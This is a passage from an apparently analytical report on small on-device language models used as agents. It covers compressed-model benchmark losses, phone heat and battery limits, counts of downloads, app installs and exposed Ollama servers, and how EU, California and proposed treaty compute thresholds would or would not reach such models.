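| BFCL v3, mainly tool calls | 77.1 | 74.4 | 70.7 |
| tau2-bench, whole tasks | 82.9 | 73.6 | 61.3 |

On tau2-bench, the phone version scores nearly 22 points lower than the original and fails more than twice as often. Over ten steps, a fall in the success rate per step from 98% to 95% would be enough to explain the drop. PrismML says in its announcement that tool calling "stays within a few points of full precision", which is fair for BFCL but not for tau2-bench. PrismML also acknowledges that long coding tasks are not yet a strength of either version.

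The usual 4-bit compression lowers scores much less than Bonsai's does. In PrismML's tests, a 17.6 GB build of the same model averaged 84.99, almost exactly the original's score. A laptop owner with enough memory for that build has little reason to use Bonsai, except for speed. On a phone, the alternative to Bonsai is a much smaller model or none. Google reports 42% on tau2-bench for Gemma 4 E4B. Bonsai's 61% looks better, even if the two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, but Bonsai is also far slower.

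Only the smaller, 1-bit version fits on a phone. PrismML says a 12 GB iPhone gives an app about 6 GB. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* is 7.2 GB because current software stores each three-valued parameter in two bits. The 1-bit version leaves little room for conversation. According to Hugging Face's copy of PrismML's model card, *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*, it needs 5.9 GB of memory at 4,000 tokens and 6.3 GB at 10,000 with the software it uses on Apple devices, unless the app also compresses the cache.

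Independent tests of Bonsai's tool use are hard to find. Notebookcheck and The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* attribute the benchmark results to PrismML, which ran the tests on a data-centre chip, not a phone. One small test of a different model suggests that compression can hurt phone-sized models more than large ones. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the converted files in Hugging Face's *LFM2.5 2.6B* scored 88% at 8 bits and 83% at 4 bits, compared with 92% for the original. With so few questions, some of that gap may be due to chance.

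In October 2026 PrismML released Ternary Bonsai 2, compressed versions of Qwen3.5 with about 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. ITHome gives their sizes as 0.43, 0.95 and 2 GB. PrismML reports that on an iPhone 18 Pro Max the largest generates up to 34 tokens per second and the smallest up to 120. A 9-billion-parameter model normally needs 4.5 GB at 4 bits, which is too much for many phones, but 2 GB would fit on most recent ones. PrismML says it trained the models to call tools on phones and to avoid repetition, and that the 9B needs about 40% fewer tokens for everyday instructions and mathematics, which saves time just as a faster chip would. But if these models lose as much performance on whole tasks as the first Bonsai did, the gain over an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model could be small.

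### Heat and battery

Speed tests usually last a few seconds, but an agent may work for many minutes. Tummalapalli and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B write the same 819-token essay 20 times on an iPhone 16 Pro, with one second between essays. As the phone warmed up, its speed fell from a peak of 40 tokens per second to about 25 by the third essay. It stayed near that speed and finished at 24.

The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by only 15%, from 12.2 tokens per second to about 10.4, but Tummalapalli and colleagues had kept its screen off and chosen settings that produce less heat. In earlier runs without those precautions, Android had cut the graphics processor to its lowest speed. The researchers tested one phone of each kind with one model. They consider the iPhone suitable for an agent that handles five or ten such requests an hour, but not for one that handles more than 20.

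PrismML reports that Bonsai, on the newer iPhone 17 Pro Max, slowed much less, from 11 to 10.8 tokens per second. The slowdown began a little over five minutes into the test, according to The Decoder.

Battery use varies more widely. The figures for the Qwen model below are based on the charge the phones lost over 20 essays, a coarse measure. The Gemma figure comes from older tests that *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) cites, and the Bonsai figure is PrismML's own estimate.

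| Phone | Model | Tokens written per 1% of battery |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 3,300 |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 1,800 |
| iPhone 14 Pro | Gemma 2B | about 1,000 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | Bonsai 27B, 3.9 GB | 672 |

At these rates, writing the 1,000 tokens of the ten-step task uses between 0.3% and 1.5% of a battery charge, or between 3% and 15% with reasoning.

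Reading a long prompt uses energy too, and researchers disagree about how much. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) calculates that when a device serves one user at a time, writing a token should take far more energy than reading one, because the device has to load all the weights for each token it writes. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) measured this on phones and found that reading took three to six times as much energy per token as writing for Llama-3.2-1B and two Qwen models. Only Gemma-2-2B matched the calculation. The likely reason is that the calculation assumes the prompt is processed in parallel, which many phone runtimes still don't do. On such a runtime, an agent that rereads 52,500 tokens to write 1,000 would use nearly all of its energy for reading.

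Laptops have fans and bigger batteries than phones, but people give them harder tasks. Pham and colleagues ran a coding agent on a MacBook Pro with an M1 Max chip, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One bug fix took about ten minutes and more than 30 calls to the model. The graphics processor repeatedly drew more than 40 watts, and its temperature stayed above 90 °C for long stretches.

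Much of this energy goes into attempts that fail:

energy per finished task = energy per attempt ÷ success rate

If Bonsai used 15% of a phone's charge per attempt and succeeded 61% of the time, as it did on tau2-bench, each completed task would use about a quarter of the battery, including failed attempts. To reduce the energy wasted on failures, Pham and colleagues trained a small program to stop attempts that are likely to fail. It runs once per attempt, after a chosen step, and its decision is based on the model's confidence in its tokens, how much the model has written, and whether it is repeating itself. On difficult web questions and coding tasks, the program saved 15% to 20% of the wasted energy and stopped fewer than 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

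Phone operating systems may also pause or close an app when the user switches to another or puts the phone away, so an ordinary chat app may well stop partway through a long task. An app can be designed to keep running. Tummalapalli and colleagues, for example, ran their Android test as a background service with the screen off, for about 50 minutes in total.

### Which limits will ease

Heat is the most stubborn limit on phones. A phone has no fan and sheds heat only through its glass and metal case, which has to stay cool enough to hold. Once it has warmed up,

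sustained speed = power the case can shed ÷ energy per token

The Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at 1.49 watts and 0.143 joules per token, which works out to 10.4 tokens per second. New phones won't have much more surface to shed heat, and their batteries improve slowly, so higher sustained speed has to come mainly from using less energy per token, through better chips, smaller files or better software. *EnerInfer* (2026) describes software that controls how fast the phone's neural-network processor and memory run. By default, phones run both at full speed during generation, even when the user would accept slower output.

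In the Galaxy test, each token took less energy after the phone slowed down, because power fell by 37% and speed by at most 22%. With the screen on, the longer running time could reverse this. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that a hot phone can use more energy in total because the work takes longer.

Computing power is improving much faster than memory bandwidth. Between Apple's M4 Pro and M5 Pro, prefill for the 3.9 GB Bonsai model rose from 133 to 421 tokens per second, while decode rose only from 26 to 44. Agents with long prompts and short outputs therefore gain more from such chips than agents that reason at length.

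Cost limits the amount of memory in a phone more than physics does. The Decoder reports that Apple's strongest on-device model already requires an iPhone with at least 12 GB. The 2026 shortage of memory chips makes it more expensive to put that much in cheaper phones, and some manufacturers may leave the amount unchanged or reduce it. In that case, the models an ordinary phone can run would depend more on compression than on new hardware.

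Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested a Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on AI chip, which could run an agent without tying up someone's phone. It generated only 6.9 tokens per second, but it drew less than 2 watts and never slowed down. At that rate, it could generate almost 600,000 tokens a day if left plugged in.

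## Counts of downloads, apps and devices

The developer of an open-weight model usually can't tell whether a copy on someone's phone or laptop still exists, or whether anyone runs it. Estimates of the edge stock, meaning all the copies now on such devices, therefore have to start from things that companies and researchers can count, such as downloads, app installs and servers that respond over the internet. The resulting numbers range from a few hundred thousand to several billion.

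### Download totals

Google's total for Gemma downloads was over 400 million on 2 April 2026, according to McCullough, and Farabet and Lacombe announced the billionth download on 20 August. Between those dates, *The Resurgence of Open Innovation* (2026), an article on the website Creati.ai, reported over 150 million downloads of Gemma 4 alone.

Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, but reports differ on the period. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says they came in the past six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprinted China Daily article, gives the figure as a cumulative total across all platforms. The cumulative reading fits the other counts better. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026),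 which tracks about 1,500 language models on that site, counted 942 million Qwen downloads up to the end of February, including 154 million in February, so fewer than 790 million came before 2026. Adding these earlier downloads to Hugging Face's 2026 count gives about 2.8 billion, and downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, could make up the rest.

| Models | Downloads | Who counted, and what |
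|---|---|---|
| Qwen | over 3 billion | Alibaba, all platforms, probably all time |
| Qwen | 2.045 billion | Hugging Face, its own site, 2026 |
| Qwen language models | 942 million | Lambert and Brand, Hugging Face, November 2023 to February 2026 |
| Gemma | over 1 billion | Google, all time |
| All Google models | 418 million | Hugging Face, its own site, 2026 |
| Llama | 476 million | Lambert and Brand, Hugging Face, November 2023 to February 2026 |
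| All Meta models | 227 million | Hugging Face, its own site, 2026 |

Google's figures are harder to reconcile. Its total for Gemma downloads rose by about 600 million between April and August, yet Hugging Face recorded only 418 million downloads of all Google's models since January. Either at least 180 million or so came from other sites, or Google counts downloads differently, perhaps by including versions converted by other people. The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* notes that Google hasn't published its method or named the platforms it draws on.

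Lambert and Brand find that about three quarters of the language model downloads they track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were downloaded 32.9 million times, as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI. But small models are also cheap to run on servers and quick to load in software tests, so these counts don't show that the models ended up on phones or laptops.

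### What one download is

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, a model often consists of several files, so the site normally counts requests for just one of them. That file is `config.json`, a short text file that describes the model. Every request for it counts as a download, including a HEAD request, which asks for a file's details without fetching its contents. A program that only checks whether its copy is up to date can therefore add a download.

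Downloads are counted differently for GGUF, the compressed format that llama.cpp uses. Each file counts separately because most people download only one, so someone who downloads a whole page with ten compressed versions of a model adds ten downloads.

Much of the download traffic is automated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, whose automatic tests download a tiny old model that hardly anyone uses. Coding agents now request files from Hugging Face too, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report by Hugging Face.

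To limit this effect, Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. They give the total for all models on the site over about five years as 1.7 billion in one place and 2.2 billion in another. By the ordinary count, one small model for comparing the meanings of sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, if The AI Wire's summary is right. That model can't call tools or generate text. The periods differ, but growth alone seems unlikely to explain why one model's count is so close to the total for the whole site. Even with the stricter method, a server that fetches the same model every day adds 365 downloads a year.

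Lambert and Brand took a different approach for their older data and filtered out days with abnormal spikes. The usual form of their test flags any day above

*Q*₃ + 2.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ mark the bottom and top of the middle half of the daily counts. If a model normally gets between 1,000 and 2,000 downloads a day, a day with more than 4,500 is an outlier. They did not apply this filter to the data from August 2025 onwards, which is when Qwen's total nearly tripled, from about 325 million to 942 million. Some of that growth may be the kind of spike that they removed from earlier years.

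Even counts of the same models can differ. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, which is more than Lambert and Brand count for the whole Llama family since late 2023. In 2026, users in a Hugging Face forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, noticed that totals had gone down and could not tell whether the site had corrected its figures or made a mistake.

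Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are still a fair guide to which models are popular, because other usage data show the same trends. This is reasonable for comparing Chinese and American models, their main subject, but less so for comparing individual model families. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models in data centres, DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model use in January 2026, although Qwen had far more downloads. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's users too unusual to represent everyone. Even an accurate ranking of models by popularity would not show how many devices run them.

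### Copies outside the count

Other copies never appear in the totals. A company can download a model once and install it on 500 laptops. Cloud services keep their own copies, as Lambert and Brand note, and people in China can download models from ModelScope. An app's developer can host the model file and send it to every user, or one person can give it to another on a memory stick.

Third parties also publish many of the copies. Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire. A count that covers only Qwen's own pages would miss the versions that laptop users are most likely to want.

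Longpre and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that personal computers receive a large share of downloads. They looked at downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 of models less than a year old, counting each user once a day. LM Studio Community, which publishes compressed files for the desktop program LM Studio, had the largest share, at 16.4%. Qwen's own pages had 4.6%. Two of the ten most downloaded models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B in a format for phones and web browsers. Each had about 1% of downloads.

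One large app could outweigh all of this. Farabet and Lacombe say that India's National Health Authority has built Gemma 4 into Aarogya Setu 2.0, an app with over 100 million Android downloads, but they don't say whether the model runs on the phone. The app could add tens of millions of on-device copies if each phone has its own, but it adds none if the model runs on a server.

To turn downloads into devices, one would need something like

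devices holding a copy ≈ *D* × *d* × *s* ÷ *k* + *c*

where *D* is the number of downloads, *k* the number of downloads for each copy that someone actually keeps, *d* the share of those copies that go to phones and laptops, *s* the share that nobody has deleted since, and *c* the number of devices that got a copy some other way. The published totals give only *D*. With a billion downloads, and leaving out *c*, guesses of *k* = 10, *d* = 10% and *s* = 50% give 5 million devices. Guesses of 2, 40% and 50% give 100 million. It is hard to say which is closer.

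### Apps on phones

App installs are closer to a count of devices. AppGoblin's *PocketPal AI* estimates that PocketPal, the open-source chat app, had 2.1 million Android installs by April 2026, up from 117,000 about a year earlier. AppGoblin puts Google's AI Edge Gallery at about 2 million Android installs in August, and AppBrain puts it at 1.7 million in June. These two figures are consistent if the app gained about 155,000 installs a month, as AppGoblin says it recently did. Both services may rely on numbers from Google Play, so their agreement is only mild evidence that the figures are right.

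App store figures leave out people who install an app from elsewhere. Google said in September 2025 that people had downloaded the Gallery's installation file 500,000 times in two months, before the app was in the Play Store.

The estimates for iPhones are nearly useless. AppGoblin estimates that the Gallery had 8,100 installs by July 2026. MWM (2026), another market-research company, reports about 700 downloads a week in March, then growth of nearly 9,800% in one week when Gemma 4 came out, which would be about 69,000 downloads that week. MWM's March figure is much too low for the Android version, so it probably refers to iPhones. If so, the app had about eight times as many downloads in that week as the installs AppGoblin estimates for its whole life.

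An install also doesn't mean that the phone has a model, because both apps download one only when the user picks it. Some people will stop when they see that the file is several gigabytes, and others delete the app after a day. Monthly active users are a better guide to how many phones have a working copy now. AppGoblin estimates 297,000 for PocketPal and 216,000 for the Gallery on Android, or 14% and 11% of installs.

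### Models that come with the phone

A phone may also have a language model that its owner never chose to download, such as Gemini Nano 4, which apps share through AICore. The Next Web (2026) says Nano 4 is based on the two phone versions of Gemma 4, but Nano isn't open-weight, so phones with it don't count towards the edge stock.

Google's total for Gemma seems to exclude these phones. The Next Web reports that Gus Martins, who works on developer relations at Google, wrote that the billion "doesn't count Android and Chrome integrations". Nano 4 was on only a few phone models when Google announced that total. Phones with older versions of Nano are more common, but those versions are also closed models.

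### Servers that anyone can reach

Ollama runs models in the background on laptops and other computers. It normally accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, but the owner can change one setting so that it accepts them from anyone on the internet. SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, looked for such machines over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

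Most of these hosts did not stay visible for long. In the scans, 36% appeared only once. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of the 7.23 million sightings. Internet providers often give a home a new IP address, so the total may include some computers more than once.

Over 48% of the hosts, or about 84,000, advertised tool calling. This is decent evidence of how many hosts had a model that could call tools, but it doesn't show that any of them was running as an agent. Ollama's reply lists what the model supports, but the program that receives the model's tool calls may have no tools. SentinelLABS therefore goes further than the evidence when it describes these hosts as configured to run code and reach external systems.

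Many of the hosts were not personal computers. About 32% were hosted by the largest cloud companies, and another 32%, or 56,000, were on telephone-company and home networks. SentinelLABS could not classify 16%. But the models they ran look like the ones people run on laptops, since 72% of the files were 4-bit and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters.

The scan could detect only a small share of the edge devices that run models. A laptop running Ollama with default settings doesn't answer requests from other computers, and even if the owner changes that, a home router will usually block requests from the internet. Phones are almost entirely absent because apps such as PocketPal run the model inside the app and don't offer it to other computers. The Next Web reports that Ollama had nearly 9 million developers by July 2026. If each had one computer, the 175,108 hosts would be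 about 2% of those computers, and the hosts on home and telephone networks would be well under 1%.

### From capable devices to agents

A device can run a model only if it has enough memory, it holds a copy only if someone has put one there, and the copy can act only if the software around it offers tools. For a given model, then, the devices fall into groups that fit inside each other:

running as an agent ≤ able to call tools ≤ holding a copy ≤ able to run it

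A low estimate for one group is also a low estimate for every group to its right, and a high estimate is also a high estimate for every group to its left.

| Group | Phones | Laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Able to run such a model | | |
| Holding a copy | roughly 300,000 to 500,000 active users of two Android apps | some part of Ollama's nearly 9 million developers |
| Able to call tools | roughly 200,000 active users of AI Edge Gallery on Android | some part of 84,000 exposed hosts, plus an unknown number of private ones |
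| Running as an agent | | |

The first row would need a count of phones and laptops in use, broken down by memory, and the memory required depends on the model. According to PocketPal's store description, reproduced in Similarweb's *4月27日 的 PocketPal AI 應用程式分析*, smaller models need at least 6 GB and better ones at least 8 GB, and old or cheap phones won't be fast enough. On laptops, Gemma 4 12B needs about 16 GB, and a model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs 24 or 32 GB. A reliable count at each of these sizes would set an upper limit for all the other rows.

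In the second row, the lower figure for phones assumes that everyone who uses the Gallery also uses PocketPal, and the higher one assumes that nobody uses both. Including other apps and iPhones could only raise these figures. If all of the roughly 4 million installs of the two apps still had a model, the figure would be at least eight times as high, but the numbers of active users make that unlikely. For laptops, the true number could be higher or lower than 9 million. Some of those developers run Ollama on servers and some have probably stopped using it, while other people use LM Studio or llama.cpp instead.

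The third row excludes PocketPal because it is mainly for chat. It includes the Gallery, which can run skills and, as Pang and colleagues describe, connect to MCP servers on Android. Gallery users still have to choose a model that supports tools, so 200,000 may be a little high for this app. The figure could also be too low for phones as a whole, because any developer can build function calling into their own app.

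The 48% from the scan may not hold for laptop users in general, because people who leave a server open to the internet are not typical users. Applied to Ollama's 9 million developers, it would give about 4.3 million. The share is probably higher among people who keep their models up to date, since the scan's most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and newer models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 support tools as standard.

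The last row is empty because none of these counts separates people who ask a question from people who start a tool-calling loop. An active user of the Gallery may have run a ten-step task, watered the flowers in Tiny Garden, or asked what is in a photo. Ollama's count of developers doesn't separate these uses either.

### Signs of how much people use them

The limited evidence suggests that few people use models on phones regularly. Similarweb ranked the Gallery 7,231st by usage among Android apps in the United States in April 2026, the month when Gemma 4 brought it a lot of publicity. Similarweb ranked PocketPal 975th among productivity apps alone. These ranks combine installs with active users and exclude people who installed the apps from outside the store.

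Files made for phones also get few downloads. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 shows 884,000 downloads for Phi-4-mini in its ordinary format and 3,070 for a Gemma 3n model packaged for LiteRT-LM, Google's runtime for phones. Gemma 4 had replaced Gemma 3n by then, which exaggerates the difference but probably doesn't explain all of a nearly 300-fold gap.

People seem to collect models on their computers more than they run them. SentinelLABS found that hosts on home and telephone networks stored more models than other hosts but were less likely to be running one when scanned. Across all networks, only about 5,000 of the 175,108 hosts had tool calling and other capabilities and were consistently available. These 5,000 were online 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models on average.

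Laptop use may be growing faster than these older scans can show. The AI Wire reports that the number of model pages on Hugging Face listing the GGUF format rose by 464% in seven months of 2026, compared with 16% for Transformers, the library researchers usually use. Many of those pages will have had hardly any visitors, since 85.6% of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

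## What laws and treaty proposals would reach

Most legal rules for AI models place duties on the company that trained the model, regardless of how many copies exist. They usually apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). A regulator can apply such a rule without knowing who has a copy of the model.

### How much training a small model takes

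During training, reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model that uses all its parameters for each token, this gives

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Google's *FunctionGemma model card* lists 270 million parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. Six times the product of those numbers gives an estimated 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula and allow an error of 30%.

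Two laws now in force use training-compute thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that generates language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train normally counts as a general-purpose model. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about each release and report serious safety incidents to the state.

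The strictest thresholds are in a draft treaty that no government has adopted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes banning new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

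The table uses the developers' own token counts. The last column shows how the MIRI draft would treat a new training run of the same size.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU general-purpose threshold | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGemma | 270 million | 6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²¹ | Below | Free, by 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | Just above | Needs approval |
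| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Above | Needs approval |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | Above | Needs approval |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 34 trillion | 5.3 × 10²³ | Above | Needs approval |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | up to 9 trillion | 0.7 to 6.5 × 10²³ | Depends on the method | Needs approval |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | Above | Needs approval |
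| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | Above | Banned |

None of these models reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold for training compute. Training Qwen3-32B, which needs a large laptop to run, took 69% of that amount, and training the phone-sized models took at most 9%. SB 53's threshold is more than 14 times the compute used to train Qwen3-32B.

The training compute estimate for Llama 3.2 1B is a range because two accepted methods give different results. The formula gives 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The other method multiplies the time the chips ran by their top speed and by the share of that speed that training used. The European Commission applies it to an unnamed 1-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, the same number of hours that Meta gives for Llama 3.2 1B. If the chips ran at half their top speed, the result is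 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the threshold. Part of the gap may come from distillation, because Meta trained the model partly on the outputs of two larger Llama models and the formula leaves out the chip time needed to run them.

Neither figure includes the compute used to train the larger models. The European Commission tells developers they need not count the compute used to train a "parent" model from which they distilled a smaller one. Muse Glimmer was distilled from Muse Spark, so Spark's training adds nothing to Glimmer's total. If developers instead reuse a parent's weights, the compute used to train those weights does count towards the systemic-risk threshold. SB 53 similarly counts further training of an existing model but doesn't mention distillation.

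Training compute is also a poor guide to what a small model can do. The examples behind the EU threshold include a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained with 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which falls below it, and a 600-million-parameter model trained with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds it. The smaller model's figures match those of Qwen3-0.6B, which in Chavan's test wrote the web search but left out the email. It exceeds the threshold only because Alibaba trained it on an enormous amount of text.

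According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, and FunctionGemma would have fallen 3% below it. The European Commission raised the threshold after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples were research projects that the law shouldn't cover. The research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

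The threshold is only an indication, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. A model below it can still count as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well, and a model above it can fall outside the category if it handles only a few. FunctionGemma seems safely outside because it is below the threshold and Google built it for one kind of task, advising against using it for conversation.

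### What the EU asks of open-weight developers

Most of the phone models in the table are therefore general-purpose models under EU law. The rules for such models have applied since 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Llama 3.2, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 came out before the rules applied, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

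According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that gives its model away does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or documentation for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative inside it. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions do not apply to a model that poses systemic risk, whatever its licence.

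A model with published weights qualifies only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it, and the developer doesn't charge for it. Apache 2.0 and MIT licences meet these conditions, so the current Gemma, Qwen and Phi models and Muse Glimmer should qualify. Llama 3.2 probably doesn't, because its licence requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the European Commission says user limits of this kind are disqualifying. A licence can include a narrow ban on dangerous uses if the ban is proportionate to the risk.

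The EU can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the AI Act, include the model's autonomy, the tools it can access and its reach, measured by registered users. The first two make this the part of the Act closest to a rule about agents. The Act presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have the model. Counting registered users works for a cloud service with accounts, but it misses copies of a Qwen file that someone downloads once and puts on 500 laptops. Designation also requires capabilities or an impact equal to those of the most advanced models, so a phone model would be unlikely to qualify.

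A person who changes a model can become its legal provider too. The European Commission expects this when the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If someone trains all the parameters of the same model further, the number of parameters cancels out of the formula, leaving

new training tokens > original training tokens ÷ 3

The limit is 12 trillion tokens for Qwen3-4B and would be 2 trillion for FunctionGemma, if that model were in scope at all. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's fine-tuning of FunctionGemma used only 17 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

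Even above the limit, the new provider has to document only the modification. Almost everyone who adapts a small model will be far below the limit, including someone who trains a model to make payments without the user's confirmation. The European Commission's stated test is whether a change makes a significant difference to a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a stand-in for that difference, but a weak one for small models, since a little training can change their behaviour a great deal.

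### The smallest cluster the MIRI draft would register

Scher and colleagues would also track chips, because a treaty can't rely on developers to report their own training runs. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Phones and laptops fall far below the limit of 16 H100s. One H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 running at half speed do about 7,900 trillion. Judging by how fast they read a prompt with Gemma 4 E2B, the Galaxy S26 Ultra does about 15 trillion and the MacBook Pro M4 about 31 trillion. Reaching the limit would therefore take roughly 520 such phones or 250 such laptops in one place.

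A laptop is also too slow for the training that these rules cover. At 31 trillion operations per second, it would take ten years to reach 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring, and about 300 years to pass the EU's one-third threshold for Qwen3-4B. Running a finished model or fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples takes far less computation, and neither text would cover it.

A cluster of sixteen H100s is just small enough to escape registration. Running at half speed, it could repeat FunctionGemma's training in two weeks and LFM3-1.7B's in about eleven months. The LFM3-1.7B run would need approval because it exceeds 10²² FLOP, but no inspectors would be at the site to notice it.

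This gap would grow as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If *C* is the compute needed today, after *t* years it is

*C* ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, in just over four years, training a model as capable as Qwen3-4B would take less than 10²² FLOP, and nobody would need permission to do it. This is one reason the draft would also ban some AI research. The argument is that without such a ban, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable".

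A reader who replied to MIRI's explanation of the thresholds wrote that enforcement would be very impractical if 10²⁰ FLOP were enough to build superintelligence, and argued for plans that don't depend on enforcement. The MacBook in the example could do 10²⁰ FLOP in about five weeks.

The draft would limit training and preserve access to current AI, so it wouldn't affect copies that people already have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also need more invasive measures to control its use. They don't propose such measures for phones or laptops.

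### Rules based on what an AI does

A tool-AI restriction would need a different kind of definition, since the same weights can serve as a tool or an agent. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, offers one in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that developers should build tool AI instead. A system that is weak in all three would face no special requirements, and the requirements would get stricter with each one that is strong.

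FunctionGemma in the flashlight app is weak by all of these measures. Gemma 4 12B running in OpenClaw is harder to classify. It handles many kinds of task and acts without approval if the user has turned off confirmations, but its scores on whole tasks suggest that it is well short of an expert human. A rule aimed only at systems that are strong in all three respects would exclude it, but a rule for systems that are strong in two might well include it.

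Aguirre also proposes compute limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. The second limit is more than six million times the speed of a phone that performs 15 trillion operations per second. Whether the proposal covered small models would therefore depend on how a regulator measured autonomy.

The regulator would first have to decide what to measure. Qwen3-4B is a passive chatbot in PocketPal but can run commands in OpenClaw. If the rule applied to the complete system, the user could move in and out of its scope by changing apps. If it applied to whatever the weights could do with suitable software, it would cover almost every model that can call tools, including copies that people use only for chat. The second version would be easier to enforce against developers, because they publish the weights openly, but it would restrict much tool AI along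 with the agents.

The EU's AI Act mostly applies regardless of how autonomous a system is. Its definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes both tools and agents. The nine banned practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include social scoring and harmful manipulation, but not acting without human approval. These bans apply to models of any size, so social scoring would still be illegal if a company ran it on a laptop.

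The Act's high-risk category depends on a system's purpose and covers hiring, education, credit and several other areas. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, summarized in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system stays in the category even if a human is involved. A program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk whether it sends the rejections itself or only shows a recruiter the list, the distinction Karnofsky used to separate agents from tools.

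The draft guidelines mention agents. If several AI systems take linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, the authorities would assess them as one system, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the work. A phone model that picks job candidates by calling tools on other machines through MCP would presumably count as part of such a system. The EU has postponed the duties for hiring and similar uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

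Some lesser duties also apply regardless of model size. Providers must mark AI-generated content from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). But the Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, such as having a laptop agent sort family photos or answer personal email, however autonomous the agent is. Ordinary laws against fraud or breaking into computers still apply to what the agent does.

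### App stores and operating systems

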